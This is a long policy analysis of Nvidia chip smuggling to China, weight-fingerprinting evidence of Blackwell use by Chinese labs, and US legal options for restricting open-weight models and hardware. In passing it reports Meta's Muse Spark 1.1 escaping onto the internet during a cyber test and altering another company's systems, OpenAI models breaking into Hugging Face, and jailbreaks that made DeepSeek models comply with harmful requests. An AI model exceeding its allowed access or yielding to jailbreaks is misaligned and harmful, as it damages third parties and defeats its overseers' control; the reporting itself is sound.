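The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang* reported that their relationship had helped at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips reach China. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* put the number of chips at 240,000, mostly H100s and H200s, and described a "labyrinth" of companies around a Shanghai firm called Century Litong. The H100 and H200 belong to Hopper, the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The two figures imply about $31,000 per chip, which is believable for that hardware.

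Even 240,000 chips would be a small part of the trade. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026) cites an estimate by the research organization Epoch AI that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through arrangements that hid their destination. If both numbers are roughly right, Alice Huang's network handled at most an eighth of those chips. A Chinese lab that wanted smuggled chips could have gone to many other sellers.

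On 1 December, Reuters reported on 110 internal contract approvals from Megaspeed, dated 2024 and 2025 and worth $13.3 billion in total, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). (The $16.7 billion in the headline is in Singapore dollars.) The total includes customer deposits, loans and data-center agreements as well as equipment orders, though it is sometimes mistaken for the value of smuggled goods. About $300 million of it comes from agreements between Megaspeed's subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a caption in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026). Reuters found nothing in the records that showed hardware reaching China or identified who had used the computing power.

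Much of that business was rental. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, placed a $1.52 billion order for 440 Blackwell systems and paid a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 systems. Both transactions amended an agreement under which customers use chips that stay in data centers outside China. US rules barred Chinese companies from owning such chips, but until November, gaps in the rules often let them rent the chips abroad. On 23 November, the day Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang, the US government blacklisted Apex and Megaspeed over concerns that they might have diverted equipment. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US rules.

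Alibaba also publishes open-weight models, called Qwen. Its dealings with Megaspeed are much better documented than DeepSeek's dealings with Alice Huang's companies, although the crackdown argument came to center on DeepSeek.

### Hardware inside China

The evidence that restricted chips reached companies linked to Alice Huang grew stronger over three weeks. According to *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026), Bloomberg on 13 November described a network of Chinese companies that had smuggled Nvidia chips, with her at its center. Reuters then examined a credit registry run by China's central bank, where borrowers list the equipment they pledge for loans. Reuters found as much as $270 million of AI servers and modules, plus $31 million of networking equipment, at companies linked to her family and associates.

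Those entries did not show that the servers contained forbidden chips, or when and how they entered China. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) relayed the findings and quoted Tencent's denial that it had ever done business with Megaspeed. Tencent owns about a tenth of the company that developed the Shanghai complex where much of the equipment was listed.

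Bloomberg identified some of the chips at the end of November. The company Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 NVL72, one of Nvidia's most powerful systems, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Reporters entered its serial number in the public warranty database of Gigabyte, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and the model matched. A second firm had listed servers with GB200 chips at the same site. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carried the story in English, and the news site bangkokbiznews (2026) gave a detailed account in Thai.

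The discovery cast doubt on Jensen Huang's argument that such systems were too big to smuggle. An NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, stands two meters tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Sending one to China without a US license has always been illegal. Bloomberg could not establish how this one got there, and Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it. Shanghai Shuoyao has confirmed that it provides services to Megaspeed but describes the relationship as ordinary commercial cooperation.

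On 2 December the New York Times reported finding nearly 400 servers in Shanghai, Anhui and Inner Mongolia, at three companies with ties to Alice Huang and her family. Like Bloomberg, it had matched serial numbers from loan filings with manufacturers' records. Most of the servers contained H100s or H200s, and 28 contained Blackwell chips. According to The Straits Times' *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), many of the filings dated from before December 2025, when Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China, while the H100 and Blackwell chips remain forbidden.

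At eight chips per server, a common arrangement, 400 servers hold about 3,200 chips, just over 1 percent of the 240,000 in The Information's report. The true number could be much higher, because the loan filings cover only equipment that companies pledged to borrow money. Still, the filings are far stronger evidence that restricted chips reached her network in China than that 240,000 did. DeepSeek was not among the companies that pledged the equipment.

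### Megaspeed's denial and Singapore's inquiry

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and that no verifiable evidence supports the allegations. In a statement on 15 November, it said that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and had played no role since. It also said it had hired outside lawyers to look into the media reports (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*).

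Questions about what the company did earlier remain despite her departure. The contract records that Reuters reviewed date from 2024 and 2025, so many of them come from her time there. She was present when officials from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, checked Megaspeed's shipments on 24 June 2025. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and held her passport.

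Singapore's home affairs ministry later said she was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson at the time, and one of the people who controlled it. The police found too little evidence that she had committed an offence, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. She left Singapore on 26 February 2026, and the country won't let her return. Singapore is still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, and prosecutors there have charged four people and four companies over server deals. Malaysia is checking whether the chips that Megaspeed's local unit imported were later shipped elsewhere.

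Investigators in Singapore interviewed her and could examine a company on their own territory, but they did not find enough to charge her. Their finding doesn't clear her of smuggling under American law, which Singapore's police don't enforce, and it didn't address whether she was a spy.

These dates also raise doubts about the promise to DeepSeek. Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in 2025, and by March 2026 Alice Huang had lost her post at the company and her access to Singapore. If her companies offered DeepSeek chips after that, they could no longer rely on an approved Nvidia customer to buy them. They might still have had chips they bought earlier, or known dealers in China. Shanghai Shuoyao's GB300 rack appeared in filings from November 2026, so at least one company close to Megaspeed could get restricted hardware.

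### How firmly US officials concluded that she worked for Beijing

News organizations have described the intelligence with varying confidence. The New York Times went furthest, first writing that spy agencies had concluded she was passing information to Beijing, then in December that officials "had determined" that she had provided information to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. China Money Network, describing the Financial Times reporting, says only that US officials reportedly believe she was connected to an espionage effort, and adds that nobody has independently established the allegations. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government. China calls the accusations groundless and a smear.

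These accounts may all be accurate, because a newspaper can learn what officials concluded without seeing the evidence. Klippenstein's article is harder to reconcile with the others because it said that Marco Rubio had exaggerated preliminary intelligence. If the intelligence was preliminary, "had determined" is too strong. Both versions depend on unnamed sources, and the government has not published the underlying material.

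Reports also differ on what she allegedly did. One allegation is that she gave information to the ministry, which is fairly weak because a Chinese executive might answer its questions out of fear of refusing. A stronger allegation is that Chinese intelligence recruited her to get close to Jensen Huang, learn about him and influence his campaign for looser chip exports. Huang has told Congress that he never gave her secrets, which could be true in either case.

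Proof of the strongest version of the allegation would make the scandal much worse for Nvidia, but it would not show that DeepSeek received chips. People can smuggle chips without being spies, and Chinese labs would want the hardware whoever supplied it. The alleged operation was also aimed at export rules, and none of these reports describes an attempt to promote open-weight models. A senator could argue that Beijing had used an agent to equip DeepSeek, which would be more serious than ordinary smuggling, but this argument would require evidence that she was an agent and that she delivered the chips.

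### Traces of Blackwell chips in the published weights

Better evidence that DeepSeek used restricted chips came out on the same day as The Information's article and was unrelated to Alice Huang. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a nonprofit research group, examined models that Chinese developers had published. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, contained traces of Blackwell hardware.

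The method relies on the numbers that software puts in a model's weights before training. They look random, but a formula generates them from a starting value called a seed. A chip divides this work among its cores, so the same seed produces a different arrangement on chips with different core counts. Nvidia's B200 and B300 have 148 cores, and its GB200 and GB300 have 152. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of the original numbers. DePue's team recovered those traces and searched for a seed and a chip that would reproduce them.

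The team tried about six trillion combinations, and a search that large will turn up some matches by luck. The team calculated that the best accidental match would reach about 8 sigma, a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation. The best matches for the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the team confirmed the match on actual Blackwell chips.

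This is strong evidence about what kind of chip generated the initial weights. A lab could in principle then train the model on another kind, though it would have little reason to. DePue points out that the traces can't show where the chips were, how the lab got access to them or whether anyone broke US law.

An American official has given some of the missing details about Moonshot. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reported that in July, Michael Kratsios of the White House accused the company of acquiring servers with GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He said this broke US export rules. Kratsios did not publish his evidence, but DePue, using a different kind of information, found that Kimi K3 had started on a GB200 or GB300, which fits the accusation.

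DeepSeek's case is less clear. Its last model with a Hopper trace was V3, from December 2024. The traces of the two V4 models, released in April 2026, match Blackwell. DePue estimates that training took six to eight weeks for the smaller model and two to three months for the larger. DeepSeek therefore had access to Blackwell chips by early 2026 at the latest, well before The Information described a recent investment and a promise of chips. If the promise came with that investment, it can't explain how DeepSeek trained V4. Alice Huang's network might have supplied DeepSeek earlier, but other sellers in the trade of two million chips might have done so instead.

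Reporters also found too few chips at the linked companies for such a model. DePue's best estimate is that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips. The rack that Bloomberg identified holds 72, and the 28 Blackwell servers in the Times's count would hold 224 if each has eight. DeepSeek could more easily have found enough chips by renting them. Apex's order with Megaspeed works out at about $3.5 million per system, which suggests full racks. If each of the 440 systems is a rack of 72 chips, the order covered about 32,000 chips, more than ten times DePue's estimate.

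### Why a ban on downloads would not stop diversion

If Alice Huang's companies did deliver Blackwell chips to DeepSeek, a ban on downloading the weights in the United States would not recover the chips or stop the next shipment. DeepSeek and users outside the United States would still have the model.

Supporters of restrictions can still make a reasonable argument from DePue's findings. Diverted chips may have helped train some of the Chinese models that Americans download most. If so, Americans benefit from breaches of their own export controls, and the labs that trained the models gain users and prestige. This argument for restrictions is better than one based on a scandal about an affair, because it doesn't depend on whether Alice Huang did anything.

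When customs officers turn away goods made by forced labor, the factory loses a sale, which gives its owner a reason to stop using forced labor. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so a ban on downloads would deprive the company of much less. A ban on paying for DeepSeek's online service would put more pressure on it, because the company earns money from that service. Such a ban would work just as well against a company that never published its weights.

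Free downloads help a lab indirectly. Programmers abroad fix its software and build products around its models, and a famous model makes it easier to hire people and raise money. An American ban would reduce those benefits. But DeepSeek would keep its investors and its customers in China, and it would want powerful chips as much as before.

A ban based on diverted chips would also have to distinguish between models. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu all match Hopper chips, but that doesn't show whether the labs got the chips legally. The H100, which China can't legally import, leaves the same trace as the H200, which it now can, and the H800, which DeepSeek disclosed using for V3. The government would have to find out where and how each lab got its chips. A general ban on Chinese open-weight models would avoid that work, but it would punish developers that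 may have followed the rules.

Chip controls address the problem much more directly, and the administration used them in November when it blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex and restricted rentals abroad. But they are hard to enforce well enough to stop a lab from training any one model. DeepSeek disclosed using 2,048 chips to train V3. If a crackdown stopped 99 percent of a flow of 240,000 chips, the remaining 2,400 would be enough to train a model like V3 again. Tighter controls would do more to limit the experiments a lab runs before a final training run and the number of customers it can serve afterwards.

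Open weights also make some violations easier to detect. DePue linked DeepSeek to Blackwell chips by analyzing numbers that DeepSeek had published, without an informant or a leaked contract. A closed Chinese model would have given him nothing to analyze. If American restrictions led Chinese labs to stop publishing, the labs could keep using diverted chips, and outsiders would lose one of the few ways to detect it.

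## Whether the US government could restrict open-weight models

The main proposals would restrict open-weight models without outlawing them. Some would make developers show that a powerful model is safe before they publish it, while others would keep Americans from using Chinese models. These two policies address different concerns and would each need their own legal basis, although ZeroHedge predicted a single crackdown.

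### The case for restriction

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the fullest argument for safety reviews. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but he thinks a company should have to reduce a model's risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights.

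MacCarthy's best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a cybersecurity test, it got onto the internet through a misconfiguration and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after releasing the model. It could still change or withdraw the model then because it had not published the weights. Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version, and MacCarthy saw no reason why that version should need less testing.

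Users can also train away a published model's safeguards, which MacCarthy says sometimes takes only minutes. Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model whose safeguards had been removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and got an answer. A novice might not be able to follow it, since growing a virus takes skill and equipment.

Some Chinese models are easy to misuse even with their safeguards in place. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a test that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. A DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. In spring 2026 the research group FAR.AI found three jailbreaks that made DeepSeek's V4-Pro comply with nearly all harmful requests, according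 to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. One of them had circulated since DeepSeek's previous release. These results reflect badly on DeepSeek's safety training, but they would be just as bad if DeepSeek had not released the weights.

Some people argue that reviewing an open model is pointless because criminals will use a modified version. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. That is true, but the developer of a closed model can see the requests and stop them. A stronger answer is that reviewers can test the open model with its safeguards already removed. Developers can also leave the most dangerous material out of the training data, which is harder to reverse than a trained refusal.

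Defenders of open weights have the better evidence on cyberattacks so far. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to contain an intrusion, and Lambert knew of no major hack that relied on such a model. But a model as strong as Mythos had been public for only about a month when he wrote.

Complaints about distillation are different because they concern how a developer made a model rather than what it can do. Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and Anthropic has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. H.R. 8283, a House bill on AI model theft (U.S. Congress, 2026), describes privately owned American models as essential to the economy and national security. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) proposed adding a measure with the same findings to a larger bill. Both measures target the unauthorized acquisition of closed models' capabilities.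 A law against that could punish Moonshot whether or not it published the resulting model.

Anthropic wants the safety tests that Amodei called for in July. It also supports giving the government power to block the release of high-risk models, according to 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*.

### The export order of June 2026

The government's boldest use of power over AI models in 2026 involved closed ones. Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, but by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI were promising the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House had also asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos. Transformer noted that officials had no specific authority to block a release and that Anthropic could in theory have refused.

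On 12 June the Commerce Department took a much more forceful step, telling Anthropic in a confidential letter that foreign nationals inside or outside the United States could not use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license. In response, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

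Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce inform a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented.

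The legal basis for Commerce's order was shaky, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explained. The regulation it relied on covers military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but Commerce applied it to nearly all foreigners. It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export, but only if the company "releases" it. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

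That objection would not help an open-weight developer, because anyone who downloads a model receives the technology itself. But the export regulations don't cover software that is already widely available to the public. Commerce therefore has a reasonable claim to authority over an American model before its developer publishes it, but a very weak one afterwards. The developer could still argue that posting a file for everyone is the kind of publication the regulations don't restrict. How that rule applies to model weights is unsettled.

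The Biden administration had accepted this limit. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights but exempted published ones, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* noted that the rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one. A stronger open release could therefore have freed some closed models from control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025.

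Export law is an even poorer tool against Chinese models. It governs what Americans send abroad, and Moonshot's weights come from Beijing.

### The July discussions about Chinese models

On 20 July, four days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios reported that US officials were again considering restrictions on Chinese models. 华侨网's *下黑手！Kimi K3发布后，美国政府被曝考虑对中国AI模型实施限制措施* (2026) relayed the details in Chinese. In 2025, the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations that Americans can't export to without a license. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had considered issuing warnings about the labs.

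The White House had also considered an order that would let American companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for leaked data. In the summer of 2025, the Commerce Department circulated a draft rule against Chinese open models under its powers over technology supply chains, but officials who feared it would harm innovation stopped it. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists limits on government purchases among the options under discussion in July 2026.

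All of these ideas targeted Chinese developers, and the supply-chain draft specifically targeted open models. Only the purchasing limits would have been confined to government use. The warnings would have needed no new law, but many companies would probably have followed them anyway, since few corporate lawyers would approve a model that the National Security Agency had called dangerous.

Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would have stopped American companies from sending it technology without a license. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* reported that a listing would effectively have blocked American access to Moonshot's models too, but downloading a model means receiving technology from Moonshot, not sending it. A listing would more likely have frightened companies away from using the models.

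These discussions weaken the idea that Huang was preventing a crackdown. Officials stopped the draft rule a year before Huang started campaigning for open weights. Axios attributed the revival partly to the departure of market-friendly officials such as Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser. One anonymous source told Axios that leading labs or their allies proposed a ban on open models every three to five months. If that account is right, the pressure for a ban was well established before the scandal.

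Congress had also begun to pressure individual companies. In the spring, two House committees asked Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, how they used Chinese models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that the pressure on Trump grew after Kimi K3's release because many companies preferred cheap Chinese models to stronger American ones. TechRepublic reported that the government had not enacted a general ban by 28 July.

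### The exemption for open models

In August the White House took the opposite approach. On 2 June Trump had signed an order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to their most advanced models, and on 4 August officials showed companies the resulting plan. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the voluntary tests would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that open-weight models from American companies would be exempt. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, described the same exemption.

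To MacCarthy, the exemption seemed to cover Chinese open models too. He attributed the exemption partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. His account is the best evidence that Huang's campaign changed a federal decision, and he disliked the result. But he was inferring the cause, and the administration had other reasons to treat open models leniently, including its wish for American alternatives to Kimi and DeepSeek.

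The exemption was also fragile. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. Officials told companies that they would not test open models for the time being, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that a jump in capabilities could bring them under review later. An exemption like this can end without a vote or public notice. If Huang's resignation was going to hurt open-weight models through federal policy, the loss of this exemption was the most likely way.

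Ending the exemption would not amount to a ban, at least on paper. The June order prohibits reading the framework as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval. In practice, companies have little room to refuse. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it a soft compliance system. The June order to Anthropic had shown what Commerce was prepared to do.

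### Bills in Congress

The bills proposed since July would regulate powerful models in general, and most would apply to open-weight developers unless Congress exempted them. On 23 July, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). To do this to an open model, the government would have to act against every service that runs it, instead of giving one order to the developer.

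On the same day, Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, with Democrat Lori Trahan among the sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) said the bill would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depended on the developer's size. A large company such as Meta or Nvidia would therefore have more duties than a start-up publishing a similar model.

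In September, senators were discussing a duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. The definition of "reasonable steps" would be critical for open weights. If it included being able to withdraw a model after release, no developer could publish weights and comply.

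On 16 October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That condition applies whether or not the weights are public, and it is much narrower than a ban on open models. Safety advocates thought the draft was too weak. Requiring the risk to be imminent would be a problem for published models, because thousands of people may have the file by then.

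Trump appeared to reject all such laws on 19 November, while Huang was still out of office. Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders "we oppose any form of robust regulation", though he also said that AI's bad elements needed careful management. He was speaking about AI in general and made no promise about open weights or Chinese models. His administration had shut foreigners out of two American models that summer without asking Congress for a law, so his statement is a better guide to which bills he might veto than to what the Commerce Department might do.

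By early December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government testers inside AI companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

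Publishing weights counts as releasing a model, so the MONITOR Act's approval rule would cover it unless the bill made an exception. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against others. This could burden open-weight developers more than any test if they had to pay for damage done by a model that someone else had altered.

The bills would also be easier to apply to American developers than to Chinese ones, because the Commerce Department can place testers in Nvidia's offices but not in Moonshot's. MacCarthy proposes making every developer follow American safety rules as a condition of access to the American market. Without a similar requirement, a strict law could slow the American open models that Lambert wanted while leaving Moonshot and DeepSeek free to publish theirs.

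None of this was close to becoming law. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, although their sponsors can reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately.

These proposals were more a response to fears about powerful AI than to the Nvidia scandal. Schiff, whom Huang had met in July, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, the day Huang testified in the Senate. The opening of the announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI. The follow-up to the Huang hearings, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, is about chips and Huang's honesty. It includes talk of subpoenas for Nvidia's directors and a hearing with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December.

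### Banning Chinese models from government work

A ban on government use would be the easiest restriction to impose. The government can choose what it buys, and Congress has often excluded foreign suppliers. In 2018, Congress barred agencies from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and from hiring contractors that used it. A federal appeals court upheld a similar ban on software from the Russian company Kaspersky the same year.

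A ban like this would raise only a weak free-speech objection, since everyone else could still publish and download the models. Few developers would notice if Congress applied it only to federal computers, but extending it to everything a contractor used would affect much of American industry, including cloud companies and defense firms.

Contractors would also struggle to know whether they were complying. A company might buy a coding tool without knowing that it runs on a modified version of Kimi. The vendor would have to disclose this, and an inspector could check only by obtaining the vendor's weights. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so comparing them with Kimi's would often reveal the connection. A new model trained on Kimi's answers would be much harder to trace.

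### Import rules

Commerce can also block technology from countries that the government considers foreign adversaries. Trump created this power in 2019 through Executive Order 13873. Commerce used it in 2024 to stop Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. The 2025 draft rule against Chinese open models also relied on supply-chain powers. According to Harvard Law Review, the order was a poor basis for restricting foreigners' access to Fable 5 because it was designed for imports. That design makes it better suited than export law to restricting Chinese models.

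But the order faces a serious legal obstacle. It relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, whose Berman Amendment protects trade in "informational materials", such as books and films. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's attempt to ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, partly because of this provision. Moonshot's American users could argue that weights are informational materials too. The government would answer that weights are more like a machine than a book, because people use them to do work.

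An import rule would also affect open-weight models less than it affected Kaspersky. Commerce let people keep using the antivirus software they already had but cut off updates, and without them the software soon stopped recognizing new viruses. Kimi K3 would keep working without updates. Its users would miss out on later versions, which would matter more each year as newer models improved.

### Limits on hosting and commercial use

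MacCarthy thinks a ban on a dangerous open model could work if the government targeted the companies that distribute and run it. Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft have to obey American law.

The size of the strongest models supports his argument. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, far more memory than a laptop has. Most Americans who use K3 therefore depend on somebody else's servers. A rule covering cloud providers and services such as OpenRouter could cut off most of these users within days. It wouldn't stop people from running small models at home, but those models are less capable.

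Congress can probably restrict Chinese models in ways that the president can't alone, as it did with TikTok. After the courts blocked Trump's ban on the app, Congress passed a law in 2024 that penalized app stores and hosting companies for distributing it, but not people for using it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025, although Trump then repeatedly put off enforcing it.

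However, the TikTok decision may not protect a law against open weights. The justices relied on the government's concern that China could collect data on 170 million Americans, which is a much smaller risk when a model runs on an American company's servers. The government would need another reason, such as the risk that a model writes code with hidden flaws or helps with cyberattacks, and would have to show that a ban addressed that risk. Americans also have a First Amendment right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1965 in a case about communist mail.

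The Atlantic Council asked how a ban on Chinese open models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, to a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or to a modified version hosted in Europe. Congress could answer all three questions in a statute, but every answer has drawbacks. A company could avoid a ban that left out modified versions by doing a few hours of extra training, while a ban that included them could make start-ups lose products they had spent years building.

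Lambert doubted that a ban would stop criminals, and Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, reported in July that downloadable weights could make a ban nearly impossible to enforce. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding, and points out that governments restrict guns anyway, with good results. But police would find it harder to take K3 out of circulation than to seize guns, because one person with a copy can make a thousand more.

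How much this matters depends on the purpose of the ban. If Congress wants American banks and hospitals to stop relying on Chinese software, it doesn't have to find every copy, because banks and hospitals will obey. If it wants to keep a dangerous model away from a skilled criminal group, closing Hugging Face's download page would delay the group only briefly.

### A license to publish

A law requiring government approval before publication would be the most effective restriction on an American developer, because the government would act before there were any copies to recall. It would also be the hardest to defend under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that make people ask the government's permission before they publish.

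Programmers have argued successfully before that the First Amendment protects publishing code. In the 1990s the government required a license to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, but the government relaxed its rules. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code.

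Courts might give weights less protection than source code. People write source code partly so that other programmers can read it, which isn't true of weights. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not what it expressed. The government would make the same argument about a model that can break into networks. A developer could reply that researchers study weights to learn how models work, and that scientists publish them to share their results.

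The details of a licensing law would therefore matter. The Supreme Court has allowed some systems of advance approval for films, but only where the censor had to go to court quickly and prove its case. Anthropic's draft bill comes closer to this than the MONITOR Act does, because the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model. That requirement disappointed safety advocates, but it could make such a law easier to defend.

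A secret standard would be harder to defend. The threshold in the White House's voluntary program is reportedly classified. If a license depended on a threshold like that, a company could spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model and only then learn that it couldn't publish it. The company would have a strong complaint that the government had denied it fair notice. Officials could also abuse their power over licenses. Platformer described critics' fears that the Trump administration would refuse to approve models it considered "woke" or demand favors in return for approval.

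No American license could stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing in China. Like Lambert, MacCarthy favors an international agreement. His would be with Beijing and cover only shared dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. China would have its own reasons to fear a model that helps people make viruses, but it has much less reason to stop its companies from giving away models that Americans use instead of paying for OpenAI's.

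## Whether the government could restrict the hardware that runs open-weight models

ZeroHedge's prediction that people would soon be unable to set up their own AI systems also applied to hardware. A government that can't recall a published model could still try to stop people from buying or renting the chips to run it. The effect would depend on the model, because some open-weight models run on a gaming computer and others need a server that costs as much as a house.

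### How much memory a model needs

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is its number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion weights at four bits each needs 15 gigabytes, which fits on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 from 2022. A model with one trillion weights at four bits each needs 500 gigabytes, which would take 21 of those cards.

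A running model also needs working memory. Most models store some intermediate results for every token in a conversation, so they don't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. If a model stores 0.1 megabytes per token, a conversation of 20,000 tokens adds 2 gigabytes, which fits on the card beside 15 gigabytes of weights. But a request of 98,000 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's published measurements, adds almost 10 gigabytes, and the total is too big for the card. The owner can then shorten the conversation or move part of the model to the computer's ordinary memory, which is much slower.

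Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, published in December 2025, has 31.6 billion weights. At four bits per weight, it takes up 15.8 gigabytes, so anyone with a 24-gigabyte gaming card can run it at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many weights and needs 1.4 terabytes, too much for a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which has 1.13 terabytes of fast memory. A server with eight of the newer B300 chips has enough memory, 2.3 terabytes, but draws about 14 kilowatts, roughly what eight ordinary American household circuits can supply.

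A determined hobbyist could still run K3 at home. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory that its graphics processor can use directly, for a little under $10,000. Three with that much memory, linked together, would hold K3's weights at four bits with 136 gigabytes to spare. They would generate answers slowly for one person, while a data-center server can handle many people at once. Restricting data-center chips would cut off people who rely on a hosted copy of K3, but to stop people from running Nemotron 3 Nano, the government would have to restrict gaming cards.

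### The rule on renting chips abroad

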